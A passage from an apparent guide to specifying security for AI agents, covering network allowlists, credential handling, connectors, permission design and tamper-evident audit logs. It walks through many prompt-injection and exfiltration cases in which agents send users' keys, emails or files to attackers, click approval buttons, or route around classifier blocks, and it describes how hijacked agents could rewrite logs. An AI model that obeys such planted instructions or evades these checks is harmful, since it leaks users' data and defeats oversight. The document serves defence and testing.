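The outgoing proxy, a program that relays the sandbox's traffic, had worked as designed. It found the destination on the list and passed the request. Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy that reads each request to its API. This proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere.

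The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request. A tester should check whether the proxy still works after an attacker gains administrator rights in the virtual machine. A proxy on the host would be harder to tamper with, and it could make the same check on requests if the product told it which token belonged to the session.

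### What an approved domain permits

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain permits every function that anyone can reach through it, including functions the domain's owner adds later.

Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* collects similar cases. Superhuman, an email assistant, could load images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. An email containing injected instructions made it submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. The default allowlist for Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, included webhook.site, where anyone can record incoming requests. Researchers received customer data from Salesforce's agent by registering an expired domain that it still trusted.

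An agent can leak data through its choice of which page to visit. Claude's web tool couldn't open addresses that the model had composed, but it could follow links in pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Choosing one of k links reveals log₂ k bits. With 26 links, each visit reveals one letter, or about 4.7 bits, so a ten-letter name takes ten visits. The attack also revealed the user's home city and employer. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

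A program can also get past filters that check only the domain by using domain fronting, which means naming a permitted host on the outside of an encrypted connection and a different one inside it. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox relies on the host name that a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Catching domain fronting takes a proxy that decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again. Such a proxy can read everything that passes through it, so it needs as much protection as the user's accounts.

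A domain is therefore too broad to be the resource r in a grant g = (r, o, s, e). For network access, r should be a host and an account on that host, and o should be a specific function, such as uploading a file.

> The agent's environment starts without network access. Each network privilege specifies one host, one account on that host, the permitted functions and an end time. All outgoing traffic passes through software outside the environment, which reads every request, including encrypted ones, and blocks any that a current privilege doesn't cover. The same rules apply to every tool that fetches or sends data for the agent.

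The tester again replaces the model with a script:

1. Grant nothing, then try a web request, a direct connection to an IP address, a UDP message and a name lookup. All must fail.
2. Grant uploads to one account on a test service. An upload to that account must work, and an upload with another account's key must fail.
3. Send a request with a permitted host name outside the encryption and a forbidden one inside. It must fail.
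4. Repeat these steps through every web tool and connector.

Step 1 is simple but worth running, because network limits can be unenforced or missing. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes a flaw in early versions of Anthropic's sandbox software. A policy with no allowed domains, the strictest setting, left the network limit unenforced. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) found no outbound restrictions in one of two commercial agent products that they tested for IBM in 2025. Step 4 is needed because limits often cover only one route. According to Anthropic, for example, the allowed-domain list for Claude Code's sandbox doesn't apply to its separate tool for fetching web pages.

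Requiring a list of permitted hosts suits tasks that use a few known services. Nobody can list in advance every host that web research will need, so for such tasks a specification should instead require removing the private data.

### A prompt pasted by an employee

During an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The employee pasted it into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their access keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the keys in 24 of those runs. This result shows how reliably this one prompt worked once someone had pasted it, not how often employees fall for such emails.

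Many defences against injection check whether the agent's actions match what the user asked for. In this case they matched, because the user's own message contained the instruction to send the keys. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

A file rule in the environment could have blocked access to the keys, and an egress rule could have blocked the transfer to an unknown address. The file rule is stronger, because an attacker who knows the allowlist can send the data through an approved service, as in the Files API case. A permission prompt would have been weaker than either rule, since an employee who trusted the email might well have clicked "Allow".

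After the exercise, staff shared the successful attack prompt on Slack, and then someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a distinctive phrase to the thread so that they could tell if an agent picked it up. Anyone who stores attack prompts for testing should keep them where deployed agents can't read them.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

A credential is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password, a key or a login token. An agent can't leak a credential that never enters its environment. Yet VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reported in May 2026 that credentials still passed through the agent in most company deployments. Ordinary project folders also contain credentials. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists common files that hold passwords or keys, and warns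 that even read-only access exposes them.

The usual remedy is a proxy that adds the secret after the request has left the sandbox. Docker's *Credentials* describes a working version from the container software company:

1. The user stores the real key in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for secrets.
2. Inside the sandbox, programs find a placeholder where they expect the key.
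3. The agent sends its request without the real key.
4. A proxy on the host recognises the destination, writes the real key into the request's login header and forwards it.

Because the proxy overwrites that header, it should also defeat the simplest form of the Files API attack. It would replace the attacker's key with the user's, so the file would be uploaded to the user's own account. A careful tester would also try putting the attacker's key elsewhere in the request.

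An agent that can't see a key can still do everything the proxy lets it do with that key, so the credential itself must have narrow permissions. In Cowork, the virtual machine receives only a token with reduced rights for one session. If the user loses trust in the agent, she can revoke that token without affecting her own login.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for companies. Each task gets a token tied to the agent and to the person who started it, and the agent's software exchanges that token for short-lived credentials that each work for one resource and action. OpenAI also distinguishes stopping an agent from revoking its access. A product needs both controls because ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already in progress.

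Tokens of this kind depend on services being able to tell the agent from its user. OpenAI wants every agent to have its own identity, linked to the responsible person. Anthropic has not decided whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and expects a blend of the two. A specification does not have to settle this question if it requires that services can tell the agent's requests from the user's.

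### A browser that is already logged in

None of this helps much when the agent works in the designer's everyday browser, where it can use every logged-in account without seeing a password. According to its May 2026 documentation, Claude Code can operate the screen on the user's actual desktop and asks permission for each application. Permission to use a browser would seem to include any accounts logged in there.

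Willison recounts two demonstrations from October 2025 by the security team at Brave, a browser maker. In one, the team asked an AI browser called Fellou to open a web page. The page contained instructions to open Gmail, read the title of the latest email and add it to an address on the attacker's site, and Fellou began following them. In the other, Perplexity's Comet browser followed instructions that were too faint for a person to see in a screenshot.

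An email account is the worst account to expose because other services send password resets there. In Willison's original example, a hostile email asks the assistant to forward the reset emails to an attacker and then delete them.

The best solution is a small outside program that holds the login and performs a single action, as with the receipts email. Where that isn't possible, some services can issue a token with limited rights. Many websites support neither option, so the agent needs a real login. The user can sign in to a single site in a fresh browser profile while the product pauses the agent and its screen capture, so that her password never enters the model's context. This still exposes the whole account, but no others, and only for the length of the task.

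> The user's passwords, keys and login sessions do not enter the agent's environment or the model's context. Each task gets its own credential, limited to that task's privileges, which the user can revoke without changing her own logins. The credential stops working within five seconds after the user revokes it or the task ends. If a site offers no such credential, the user may sign in to that site only, in a browser profile created for the task, and the product ends the session on the site's server afterwards.

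To test this, the tester plants marked passwords and keys in the keychain, the everyday browser and the user's settings, then searches for them in the agent's environment and in everything sent to the model. The search can include the configuration of code repositories. hi120ki's blog review of Anthropic's hosted agents, *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, concludes that code in the sandbox can't access credentials, but also reports that repository tokens are embedded in the local Git remote, which such code might be able to read.

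The tester then copies the task's credential to a second computer and sends a request with it every second. In one run the user revokes the credential, and in another the task ends without a revocation. In both runs, the requests must start to fail within five seconds. A product that only deletes the cookie from the agent's browser would not pass, because the copy would still work. Some websites can't end a single session on request, so a product must refuse to log in to them to meet the requirement.

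### Connectors and remote tools

A connector links the agent to a service such as a calendar, a document store or a customer database. Like a local tool server, it bypasses much of the sandbox by design.

The operator of a remote connector can also change it at any time after the user has approved it, whereas a company can inspect a local tool and keep a particular version of it. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write, or a new destination, in an update. It advises keeping new actions blocked until the responsible person has reviewed them. Anthropic continuously reviews the connectors in its own directory and advises treating all others as untrusted.

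Connectors that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed this with Microsoft's office agent in May 2026. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asked permission before sending an email or Teams message. In practice, it didn't ask when the recipient was the user herself. That exception seems harmless alone, but the agent could also create download links that worked for anyone who had them, and its messages could contain images from outside websites.

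The attacker's instructions took up five lines of an 81-line skill file. They made the agent send the user a message with images whose addresses contained the download links. When the user opened the message, her own program requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker's site. The attack worked in all five trials. Limiting the agent to one trusted recipient would not have stopped it, because the recipient's program leaked the links.

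> When the user approves a connector, the product records the connector's operator and address, and the name, description and inputs of each action. The product blocks any new or changed action until the user approves it. Reading and sending are separate privileges, even within one connector. Messages the agent sends cannot make the recipient's software contact another address.

The tester sets up a connector with one reading action and approves it, then adds a sending action and rewrites the reading action's description. The product must block both. Next, the script tries to send messages with a remote image and a link that shows a preview, while the tester watches for requests at the address they point to.

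This requirement has a gap that no test on the user's computer can close, because the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does without changing its description. For example, the operator could start keeping a copy of every document the tool receives. A specification should therefore treat anything sent to a remote tool as disclosed to its operator, and require a data privilege that names that operator.

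### Email in the receipts task

The allowlist can be empty for the receipts task because the virtual machine already holds the PDFs and the spreadsheet, and the agent loop contacts the model's provider from outside the machine. The loop's connection still needs its own rule, which restricts it to the designer's account with that provider.

Sending the email is the purpose of the task and the only remaining way for data to leave the virtual machine. The email program runs outside the virtual machine and keeps the mail login in the host's keychain. The designer enters the accountant's address before the agent reads any receipts, and the program has no field for a second address. She also writes the subject and the message, so a hijacked agent can't use them to carry data or trick the accountant.

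The spreadsheet needs the same care as the messages in Microsoft's case. Some spreadsheet formulas fetch data from a web address, and a hijacked agent could write one with figures from the receipts in the address. The accountant's computer might then send those figures to the attacker when he opened the file. Before sending the spreadsheet, the program should therefore copy the dates, suppliers and amounts into a new file as plain values and leave out formulas, links, macros and images. The designer loses her automatic totals unless the program calculates them.

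An agent that follows the instruction in the twenty-third receipt now has nowhere to send the tax return, even if the designer left a copy in the receipts folder by mistake. The instruction could still make the agent falsify an amount, which the program would then send to the accountant.

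## Deciding which actions need permission

Sending the spreadsheet is the only step in the receipts task that the designer can't undo, and just before it is her last chance to notice a false amount. There is good reason for the agent to ask her permission at that point, and much less reason to ask before each of the hundreds of clicks that lead up to it. A specification therefore has to sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need a person's permission, and those it may never take. This sorting is difficult for an agent that works through a screen, because software often can't determine what an action will do.

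### Clicks without a declared meaning

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a study of desktop agents, lists the main mouse commands its agents could use: click, right-click, double-click, triple-click, move and drag, each with a pair of screen coordinates. In a mail program, click(742, 64) might save a draft, while click(812, 64) sends it. A rule such as "ask before sending email" can't work until other software identifies what is at those coordinates.

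The operating system tracks which program owns each window, so a list of permitted applications can keep the agent out of a terminal or a password manager. But permission to use a mail program covers reading, sending and deleting mail, and permission to use a browser covers almost everything.

A structured connector replaces the click with a call that software can check, such as send_email(to, subject, body). Many programs have no connector, though, and the check is useless if the agent can get the same result another way. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a policy that guards the dialog for sharing a code repository but not a command-line tool that reaches the same data.

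Zhu and Wang propose translating every request, from whatever interface, into one description of its effect: who does what, to which resource, for which recipient. If the policy allows the effect, the agent gets a single-use ticket for that route, so a ticket obtained through the dialog doesn't work on the command line. The system checks everything again just before the effect happens, in case something has changed. They tested this on a reference model with 60 routes. Their proofs cover only the routes that a deployer has listed, so any route the deployer forgets is left open.

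Where the check runs and what it examines also matter. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that even advanced governance tools run in the same process as the agent they supervise. Checks on a tool's parameters can also miss what a program started by that tool does. In one of the IBM penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues bypassed a list of permitted commands that relied on text matching. The developers had banned one option that lets the search tool "find" run other programs, but not a second option that does the same.

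#### An agent that clicks "Approve"

For some actions, the service that carries them out is the best place to check permission. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) gave browser agents a harmless task, such as summarising a web page. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that the work was blocked until someone cleared an access review. The agents followed a link and pressed "Approve access", which gave an outside program access to the user's account. In a second scenario, they registered an attacker's address to receive the account's billing events. The attack succeeded in all 73 runs, with agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. When Haiku was told that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded.

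Hossen then had the service keep a list of the exact approvals that the user's task named. The list was fixed before the agent started. The agents sent the forbidden request in all 70 further attack runs, and the service rejected it every time. Approvals named in the task went through in all 73 control runs. The trial used Hossen's own test server, and real services would have to accept such a list from the agent's product. The more immediate lesson for drafters is that a consent screen built for people doesn't protect them when an agent can click the approval button.

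### Research designs and their cost in completed tasks

#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 for agents that call tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes its parts. In the receipts task they would work like this:

1. A planning model reads only the designer's request and writes a short program: extract the date, supplier and amount from each receipt, fill in the spreadsheet, and email it to the accountant.
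2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a value from a receipt, a second model reads the receipt and returns the value. This model can't call tools or add steps.
4. The interpreter tags the value, for example with its source.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies policies to the tags. One policy might refuse to send email to any address that came from a receipt.

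The hidden instruction in the twenty-third receipt reaches only the second model, so it can change an amount but can't make the program look for a tax return.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to screens. The planner never sees the screen, so it must write a branch in advance for every situation it expects. At each step, a vision model describes the screen, another model answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether there is a cookie notice, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls on a benchmark of ordinary tools.

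The adaptation loses step 5, because a policy can't be applied to a click that has no fixed meaning. This allows an attack that the researchers call branch steering. For example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and because the plan already contains a step for closing cookie notices, the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. The researchers tried two ways of cross-checking what the vision model reported, and attacks got past both.

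The protected agent completes far fewer tasks. Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, and it counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the protected agent completed 31 of the 109, or 28%. The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for a product, because repeated attempts can repeat actions such as sending an email. Better planning models would probably narrow the gap, since the choice of planner affected the results more than the choice of vision model.

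#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls an agent's tool calls with rules about tool names and arguments. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, such as a rule that the agent may email only the accountant. Ordinary software then checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

Agents often learn during a task that they need something more, so the model can propose new rules. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A solver, which is a program for settling logical questions, checks whether the new policy P′ satisfies

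A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new policy takes effect at once if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. An attacker may persuade the model to propose wider rules, but that alone can't bring them into force.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against tool-using agents, Progent cut the share of successful attack scenarios from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and the test approved them all automatically to imitate a careless user. A careful user might do better. These results are much better than CaMeL's on the screen, but they depend on typed tool calls. On a raw desktop, a Progent rule could only permit or forbid coordinates.

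#### AC4A and CSAgent

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a file for each site that links parts of the page to resources and operations, so that permissions can be applied to them. In Outlook's calendar, for instance, the "Save" button requires permission to write to the date shown in the form. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A hides every element the agent has no permission to use. The same permissions apply if the agent calls the calendar's programming interface instead.

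Elements that the file doesn't mention stay visible and usable. This suits headings and logos, but if a site adds a "Delete all" button, the agent can press it until someone updates the file. A specification should reverse this default for anything that can be clicked. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, which shows that it can work but doesn't measure how often agents complete their tasks.

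Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) present CSAgent in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*. It determines what an action means by tracing each button to the code that runs when someone presses it. Developers write policies for those functions in advance, and an operating system service checks these policies before each action. Across three benchmarks, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, while reducing utility by 9.33% and increasing delay by 6.83%. The screen-based benchmark used Android apps, and the method needs access to an application's code, so the results may not apply to commercial desktop software.

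Few of these ideas have reached products. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, finds that commercial agents mostly ask the user or leave the decision to another model.

### What the Claude Code figures show

Most of the public evidence on human approval comes from Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026.

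Neither number measures how often users miss attacks, because most prompts concern safe commands, which users ought to approve. If ten prompts in 10,000 are dangerous, refusing all ten instead of approving them lowers the overall approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command.

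To measure how often people miss dangers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the fall within a session is consistent with fatigue and is better evidence of it than the approval rate.

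Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% with the sandbox in the company's internal use. This figure measures how often users were interrupted, not how many attacks were stopped, and a product that never asked for permission would show a 100% reduction.

The third figure concerns auto mode, in which a model decides on actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts them:

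1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check, as do narrow commands that the user has already allowed.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the developer can review them later.
3. For everything else, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into agreeing, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an injection.
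4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product asks the user.

The claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions is based on 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, a true miss rate from about 9% to 30% would fit the result. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed. The cases involve an agent that went too far in trying to help, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an attacker.

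Other tests gave very different results. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these passed as ordinary file edits under step 2. The result depends more on the set of actions tested than on the classifier's general skill, so a vendor who quotes a catch rate should have to publish the actions used to measure it.

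The evidence supports using auto mode in place of users who approve requests without paying attention. Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review when the stakes are high. In October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps, but the published safety data are only about Claude Code. Office workers give their agents different tasks, and no comparable figures exist for those tasks.

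### Asking about every action

Microsoft has a good reason for wanting users to approve every action. The designer knows things that no policy contains, for example that her accountant has never asked for a tax return by email. If she considered each action carefully, she would stop the attack.

She wouldn't be able to consider them all. If the agent opens each receipt, switches to the spreadsheet, enters three values and closes the receipt, the forty receipts take 240 actions. The hidden instruction takes effect after she has approved more than 130 of them, well past the point where Anthropic's testers had almost stopped refusing anything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes more generally that a system which asks more often can be less safe, because each question uses up attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google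 DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this with attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

Even a fresh and attentive user might lack the facts needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not contain them. Prompts also tend to show a command when the user needs to know its effect. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One user approved a routine request to run a setup script, which let the script run whatever code it contained.

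The user should therefore decide what the agent may do, as the principle says, but she should make most of those decisions earlier. She can approve the folder, the spreadsheet and the recipient once, before the agent has read anything from a stranger, and later approve only the few actions that would be hard to reverse. The product still shouldn't rely much on her approval, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. It should block anything the task clearly doesn't need, whether or not she approves it.

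### Settings that run before consent

A permission prompt can't prevent an action that the product takes before showing it. For example, Claude Code ran commands from a downloaded project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so answering no didn't stop them. The victim could be a developer who had downloaded the project only to review someone else's proposed change.

Delaying only the commands would not be enough, because a setting that runs no commands can still redirect the agent's traffic to an attacker. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer the way they would treat a request from the internet.

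> Until the user has agreed to trust a folder, no file in that folder can change the product's settings, start a program or cause a network connection.

The tester prepares a folder with one settings file that starts a program and another that redirects traffic to a test server. The tester opens the folder, leaves the permission prompt unanswered for a minute, and then answers no. The program must not start, and the server must receive nothing. The tester then repeats the test and answers yes to confirm that the files work.

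### Sorting actions into automatic, ask and never

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. A specification that sorts actions this way has to define how the vendor assigns each action to a category. The following procedure uses two properties that a tester can check: whether the product can reverse the action's effect, and how far the effect reaches.

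1. Describe the effect: what changes, where, and who receives anything. If the software can't tell, it assumes the worst effect that the sandbox allows.
2. Refuse the action if it falls outside the current grants, widens the agent's own permissions, answers a permission prompt, alters the log, or gives someone else lasting access to an account.
3. Decide whether the product could restore the earlier state by itself, from copies that the agent can't touch. If it would need another person's help, the effect counts as irreversible.
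4. Decide whether the effect stays in the agent's disposable environment, changes the user's own files or accounts, or reaches other people, money or outside services.
5. Look up the result:

| | Disposable environment | User's own files and accounts | Other people, money or outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Automatic | Automatic | Ask |
| Irreversible | Automatic | Ask | Ask if the user named the recipient or target before the task; otherwise never |

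Step 1 largely solves the problem of clicks. In a virtual machine with no network, no logins and only copies of files, the worst a click can do is ruin a copy, so the product can let the agent click freely without knowing what any button does. On the designer's everyday desktop, an unidentified click could send an email or delete her photos, so the product would have to ask permission for every one. A vendor can avoid these requests by isolating the agent or by translating its clicks, and isolation is easier to test.

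In the receipts task, the procedure gives these results:

| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a receipt in the shared folder | No, but the designer has granted it | Agent's environment | Automatic |
| Click and type in the copied spreadsheet | Yes | Agent's environment | Automatic |
| Write the result back to the original | Yes, from the saved copy | Her own file | Automatic |
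| Email the spreadsheet to the accountant | No | One person she named | Ask |
| Add a second recipient | No | A stranger | Never |
| Open the tax return | No | Outside the grants | Never |
| Approve an outside program's access to her mailbox | Not reliably | A stranger, indefinitely | Never |

A vendor might prefer to have the agent ask the designer for permission to use the tax return, since accountants sometimes need one. But the agent would be asking after it had read forty documents from other people, and an attacker could supply a convincing reason for the request. Refusing is less convenient for the designer when the need is real, because she has to start a new task and share the file herself, but it ensures that the decision to share it begins with her rather than with text in a receipt.

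The procedure judges one action at a time, so it can miss a harmful combination, such as reading a private file and later sending a permitted message that contains it. The limits on network access have to guard against such combinations. The procedure also shouldn't learn from the user's habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a product that treats it as a preference could grant more permissions to the agents of the most tired users. The study also suggests showing in the permission prompt whether the user could recover from the action.

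Software outside the model classifies each effect of the agent's actions as "automatic", "ask" or "never" before it happens, whichever interface the agent uses. For "ask", a window that the agent can't operate shows the user the effect, the recipient, the exact content and whether the product can undo the effect. Each approval covers one effect and lapses if any of these details change. For "never", the action fails without a prompt.

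The tester's script attempts the same "ask" action through a click, a keyboard shortcut, a command and a connector, and each attempt must produce a prompt. The script also tries to press "Allow" itself. Then the tester approves an email, and the script replaces the attachment before the email is sent. The product must stop the email and show a new prompt.

With these rules, the designer sees only one prompt during the task. It shows the accountant's address and the forty rows that the email program will send. A good product would also display each amount beside an image of its receipt, so that she could notice if a supplier's £84 had become £840. She might still click "Send" without looking, so the accountant should also check the figures against the receipts.

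## Specifying the audit log

Suppose the designer clicks "Send" without checking the amounts. Two months later, her accountant asks why her accounts show £840 for a supplier who charged £84. The agent may have misread the receipt, she may have typed over the cell herself, or a stranger may have planted an instruction. A log can show which of these happened, provided it records what the agent read and a hijacked agent couldn't alter it.

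### What a record needs to contain

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied how much an investigator could reconstruct from the files that OpenClaw leaves on a computer. They installed it in a virtual machine, saved a copy of the disk after each action and compared the copies. The session transcripts were the richest source, with messages, tool calls and results. But OpenClaw didn't store the exact context that the model received or explicitly log which tools were available, and it deleted runtime logs more than 24 hours old. It also kept the transcripts in the user's home folder, where an agent with the user's permissions can edit them. A tool call that appears in the runtime logs but not in the transcript suggests tampering, but an investigator may have only a day to find it before OpenClaw deletes those logs.

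Repeating the task won't recover what the log left out, because the agent may act differently the next time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file. Operating system logs don't help much either. They can show that a program opened a file, but *HANSARD* (2026) points out that text influences an agent through its content, and the kernel can't observe that influence. The log has to include the text of the twenty-third receipt to connect that receipt with what the agent did next.

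Each record needs these fields:

- **Number and time:** a sequence number that never restarts, and the time on the recorder's own clock.
- **Who acted:** the user, the agent or another program, with the agent's model and software version.
- **Task:** the user's request and the grants in force.
- **Input:** everything that entered the model's context since the last record, and where it came from.
- **Action:** the command and its effect. "Click at (812, 64)" would mean nothing two months later.
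- **Target:** the file affected, or the host, account and function on a remote service.
- **Permission decision:** automatic, ask or never, the rule behind it, and the user's answer if the product asked.
- **Result:** success or failure, and a fingerprint of any file that the action changed or sent.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has a similar list and adds the chain of delegation when one agent hands work to another. In a worked example in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), the log also records the version of the policy that allowed the action, so an investigator can check the decision against the rules in force at the time.

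The model's input at each step is its whole message list, but the log can store each addition to the list once, and an investigator can rebuild the list for any step. If each of 240 actions adds 2 KB, this takes 480 KB, while saving the full list every time takes about 58 MB. When the loop replaces old messages with a summary to save space, the log has to store the summary too.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also asks developers to log the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Reasoning can give an investigator a lead, but several leading providers release only summaries of it. Gruber and Hilgert also cite research showing that models often leave cues that shaped their answers out of their reasoning. A specification should make reasoning an optional field and rule it out as proof of why an agent acted.

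Here are three records from the receipts task, with the limits on files and email in place:

| Field | Opening the receipt | Looking for the tax return | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 133, 10:11:00 | 134, 10:11:05 | 243, 10:21:04 |
| Who acted | Receipts agent | Receipts agent | Email program, for the receipts agent |
| Task | Enter forty receipts and email the spreadsheet, for the designer | Same | Same |
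| Input | Screenshot of the receipts folder | Text of receipt 23, including the hidden instruction | Finished spreadsheet, fingerprint 5b90… |
| Action | Open file | Search folder | Send one attachment |
| Target | Receipt 23, fingerprint 7c1e… | Documents folder | Accountant's address, from the designer's mail account |
| Permission decision | Automatic, under the grant for the receipts folder | Never, because the folder is outside the grants | Ask; the designer approved fingerprint 5b90… at 10:20:58 |
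| Result | Success | Failure | Mail server accepted the message |

An investigator would start with the failed search, because the designer never asked for it, and would find the hidden instruction in the same record. A few records later, the investigator would see the agent typing 840. The matching fingerprints in the email record show that the designer approved the exact file the program sent, including the wrong amount.

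### Separating the agent's actions from the user's

If the designer had changed the cell herself, the log would need to show that too. Giving the agent a separate account helps distinguish its actions from hers. Microsoft (2025) says that administrators can use their ordinary account and event-log tools to observe what agents do under such accounts. This doesn't work when an agent operates the user's own desktop, because the system attributes every click to her. It also doesn't work on remote services if the agent uses her login, since the mail provider's log would name only the designer.

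Mistaken attribution can also arise inside the agent. OpenClaw's main agent can start subagents to handle parts of a task, and the subagents' transcripts label the main agent's instructions as messages from the user. An investigator who read only a subagent's transcript could conclude that a person had given instructions that no person had seen.

Every record identifies the user, agent or program that acted. For an agent's action, the record also identifies the task and any other agent that requested the action. The log never records an instruction from one agent to another as an instruction from the user.

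The two-email test described for Microsoft's version of this goal is easy to pass by luck, so this test uses 20 actions, such as editing a cell or deleting a file. For each action, a tester tosses a coin to decide whether to perform it by hand or have a script perform it through the agent loop. A second tester, who sees only the log, must attribute all 20 correctly, which someone guessing would manage about once in a million attempts. The testers then repeat the exercise with a subagent in place of the script.

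### Hash chains

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A hash chain uses the function to tie each record to all the earlier ones. If rᵢ is record number i and hᵢ is its chain value, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

where || means joining two pieces of data end to end and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

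Suppose an attacker changes record 134 so that the failed search looks like a harmless click. H then gives a different h₁₃₄, and because each value feeds into the next, every later value changes too. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the stored values no longer match. Recomputing the chain also exposes an attacker who deletes a record from the middle, inserts one or swaps two. But it doesn't expose one who cuts records off the end, because the remaining records form a valid shorter chain.

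The formula contains no secret, which is a more serious weakness. An attacker who can write to the whole log can change record 134 and recompute the 110 chain values from there to record 243 in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will pass every check.

With an outside anchor, the recorder regularly copies the latest chain value to a service that the attacker can't alter, so a rewritten chain no longer matches the copy. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a permission gateway that keeps a chained log on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Kodathala acknowledges that even there, a privileged user could rewrite the entire database undetected without an outside anchor. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its chain on a blockchain, though any service outside the attacker's control would do.

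Anchoring adds almost no overhead, since a SHA-256 value takes up only 32 bytes, and the value reveals practically nothing about the receipts. The interval between anchors matters more, because an attacker can still rewrite any records added since the last one. At one action every five seconds, anchoring every hour leaves up to 720 records exposed, while anchoring every minute leaves up to 12. An anchor can't restore deleted records, so the recorder should also send a copy of the records.

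#### Evolving keys

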